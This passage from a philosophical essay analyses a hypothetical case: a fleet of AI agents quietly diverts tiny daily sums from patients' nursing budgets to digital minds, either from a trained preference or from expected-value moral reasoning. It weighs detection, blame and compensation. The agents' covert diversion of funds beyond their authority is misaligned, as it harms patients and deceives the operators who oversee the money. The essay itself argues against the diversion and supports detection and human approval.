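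Training might instead produce the preference without anyone noticing, much as screening software can come to favour machine-written applications. Whether that excuses anybody depends on who could have found out. Suppose each agent's daily spending on nursing varies by about $5 (one standard deviation) for innocent reasons. In the records of a single agent, a shift of 2 cents a day would reach twice the standard error only after

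(2 × 5 / 0.02)² = 250,000 days,

or about 685 years. For the whole fleet, if the variations are independent, the standard deviation of the daily total is

$5 × √10,000,000 ≈ $16,000.

The diversion shifts that total by $200,000, more than twelve times as much. An operator that knows roughly what the total should be could detect the diversion on the first day. This operator has no excuse for examining agents only individually, because it alone holds all the accounts. A developer that sold the agents to thousands of operators may never see a total, but it could still test for the preference directly by giving the agents many choices between patients and digital minds.

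Agents could also reach the preference by moral reasoning. An agent might think there is a 1 per cent chance that digital minds have morally important interests, and that if they do, a dollar does a thousand times as much good for them as for a patient. The expected benefit of moving a dollar would then be

0.01 × 1,000 = 10

times what the patient loses. Nobody gave the agent this conclusion. But philosophers have published arguments of this kind for years, so a developer that builds agents to act on moral arguments has reason to expect that some will find them convincing. It can respond by not letting agents move money on the strength of such arguments without a person's approval.

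The agreement of ten million agents would add little support to the conclusion. If they all run on the same model, an error that misleads one is likely to mislead the rest. The thousandfold benefit in the calculation could be such an error.

### If the agents are moral agents

Agents that weigh moral reasons, understand them and could have decided otherwise might be moral agents. If so, and if the diversion is wrong, they deserve blame for it. It is less clear what this means for their developers and operators.

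The best argument for relieving the developer of responsibility compares it to a parent. Parents who raise a daughter to think for herself are not to blame if, as an adult, she embezzles money for a good cause, because she made an informed decision of her own. Similarly, a developer could say that it made beings capable of moral judgment and that the judgment they reached was theirs.

But a developer usually has much more control than a parent. It can test an agent's motives before giving it a job, change them in an update, and decide whether to make one copy or ten million. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would be objectionable to engineer a new mind's preferences precisely, and compare this to genetically engineering children to have particular dispositions. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), they suggest that designing AI systems to have specific motivations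 is not generally wrong. Either way, a developer that fixes a mind's motives in such detail can hardly disclaim responsibility for the results. The comparison with parents fits better if the developer deliberately left the agents free to form their own values.

The operator is more like the embezzler's employer, which is still at fault if it gave her access to every account and never checked the books.

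As with OpenAI, the company's own failures are the same whether or not its agents are moral agents, so any blame the agents deserve does not reduce the company's. Some people would say it does because the two share the blame, but that is the pie fallacy again.

The agents' status can still affect the company's responsibility indirectly. A reasoned decision may be harder to foresee than a fixed routine. And if the agents have moral claims of their own, it might be wrong to rewrite their values or delete them, which would leave the company fewer permissible ways to stop them. But the company could still revoke their access to the accounts, as any employer may do with someone it no longer trusts. So in most versions of the case, the agents' guilt does not reduce the company's responsibility. That responsibility becomes small only if the company took reasonable care, limited what the agents could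 access, and stopped them as soon as it could have known what they were doing.

An agent that bears responsibility may object that it moved only 2 cents a day. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest that closely related copies of an AI may share responsibility, just as a person today is responsible for what she did years ago. On that view, the copies are collectively responsible for the $73 million, and none can excuse itself by pointing to its own 2 cents, any more than the engineer could excuse himself by pointing to a single machine. But if one copy considers the same argument and refuses to move any money, it would be unfair to blame that copy for what the others did.

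Punishing the agents may achieve little. Bostrom and Shulman note that threats of personal punishment don't deter minds that are willing to sacrifice themselves for a common goal, so sanctions might have to target the group's goals or the minds' creators. Agents devoted to digital minds might accept deletion as long as the money kept going to those minds. Cutting off the minds' computing power would defeat the agents' goal, but it would also hurt digital minds that had done nothing wrong. These problems are a practical reason for the law to pursue the company, even where the agents deserve most of the blame.

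### Whether larger gains can justify the loss

A utilitarian can argue for diverting resources from people to digital minds if the digital minds gain far more than people lose. Shulman and Bostrom say that if such "super-beneficiaries" already exist and everyone complies perfectly, simple utilitarianism would have us give them everything and let humanity die out once people are no longer useful.

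One needn't be a utilitarian to find some force in this argument. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, Rachels (1979) defended the Equivalence Thesis, that letting people die is as bad as killing them. If that is right, and digital minds matter as much as people, an agent that lets a million digital minds be deleted can't defend itself by saying that it didn't delete them. Even McMahan, who did much to refine the distinction between killing and letting die, had doubts about it. In the abstract of *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), he suggests that the intuitions behind it may be less well grounded than one could wish. On the article's last page, quoted in the collection *doing and allowing*, he asks whether how someone acts on one occasion could matter more than the whole life that would be lost.

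A defender of the diversion could also argue that people's objections to it depend on how they describe the case. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the programmes were described by the number of people saved, 72 per cent chose to save 200 for certain rather than take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, but when the same outcomes were described by the number who would die, 78 per cent chose the gamble. The patients' nursing may likewise seem more important than the digital minds' computing only because people see taking away the nursing as a loss and withholding the computing as a missed gain.

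Frances Kamm answers this kind of argument with a case in which everyone faces a loss. A driver is taking five healthy people to get anti-venom before poisonous snakes reach the town, and she can arrive in time only by running over someone who is blocking the road. Killing that person still seems wrong, even though the five will otherwise lose their lives. Digital minds that face deletion are in the same position as the five passengers, so framing alone doesn't explain why taking resources from the patients seems wrong.

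Quinn's deeper reason, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that something belongs to a person only if their say over it can override the greater needs of others. Super-beneficiaries make this point much more important because they could make better use of almost anything a person has, whereas other people's needs are only sometimes greater. If a greater benefit were enough to justify taking something, no person would securely own their savings, or even their body. This is a strong argument against taking people's possessions. It is a weaker argument against taking from a public budget, which patients have a claim to but don't own, and weaker still against taking from the operator's own profits.

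Quinn's argument would be suspect if it protected only humans. Shulman and Bostrom warn that past arguments for privilege have been used to justify oppressing people and abusing animals, and they ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. But the same protection could cover what digital minds own. A rule against taking a person's savings to help a digital mind does not discriminate if it also forbids taking a digital mind's savings to help someone else.

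Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. A utilitarian would find the split almost as good as the second option. Shulman and Bostrom think people might find it at least 90 per cent as good as the first, because digital minds would make the world so much richer that even a tiny share would be enormous. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* notes that this reasoning needs a further assumption, presumably that extra wealth does little for people who already live very well. Neither condition holds for the fleet, which takes money from nursing budgets and does not make the world richer. The compromise would be a good reason to plan how to share the gains of a digital economy, but it does not support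 moving patients' money now.

### Whether the company may plead the gains

Even if the gains were large enough to justify diverting the money, the company might not be entitled to that defence. If training produced the preference and nobody noticed, the company never acted for the sake of digital minds. Similarly, a vandal who breaks his neighbour's window and happens to let out gas that would have killed her can't claim he was rescuing her.

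A company that meant to benefit digital minds may have created their need itself. Suppose it starts a million digital minds that it can't afford to run, and its agents then take money from patients to keep the minds alive. Bostrom and Shulman argue that those who create AI systems with moral status have a duty to consider their welfare. Elsewhere they imagine a rule requiring prospective parents to post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs. A company that creates needy minds without setting money aside has neglected its duty, and it shouldn't pass the cost on to the patients. The minds may still have a strong claim to help, first from the company and then perhaps from the public.

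The defence is even weaker if the new minds would not have existed without the diverted money. Jan Narveson summed up one view as making people happy rather than making happy people. On this view, failing to create a happy mind deprives nobody. Most philosophers reject the strictest version because it could imply that there is no reason to protect future generations from climate change. A weaker version gives some priority to those who already exist, so the patients have the better claim unless the new minds would gain far more.

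The company might also profit from the diversion. If it sells the computing power, the $73 million becomes its revenue, which gives it a reason to overestimate how much digital minds feel. It should at least have let someone else judge, for example by asking the legislature or the owners of the money for permission. An agent that took the moral argument seriously could have asked for permission too. A hospital accountant who secretly moved small sums from patients' care to famine relief could not defend herself by saying the money did more good abroad, because she could have openly argued for a donation and accepted the answer.

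Finally, someone who is justified in taking something can still owe compensation for it. A hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard does nothing wrong, but he owes the owner for the broken door. If saving a million digital minds justified taking $7,300 worth of care from each of 10,000 patients, somebody would still owe those patients $73 million. A company that can afford to repay them could have paid for the computing itself, so it can't claim that it had to take their care.
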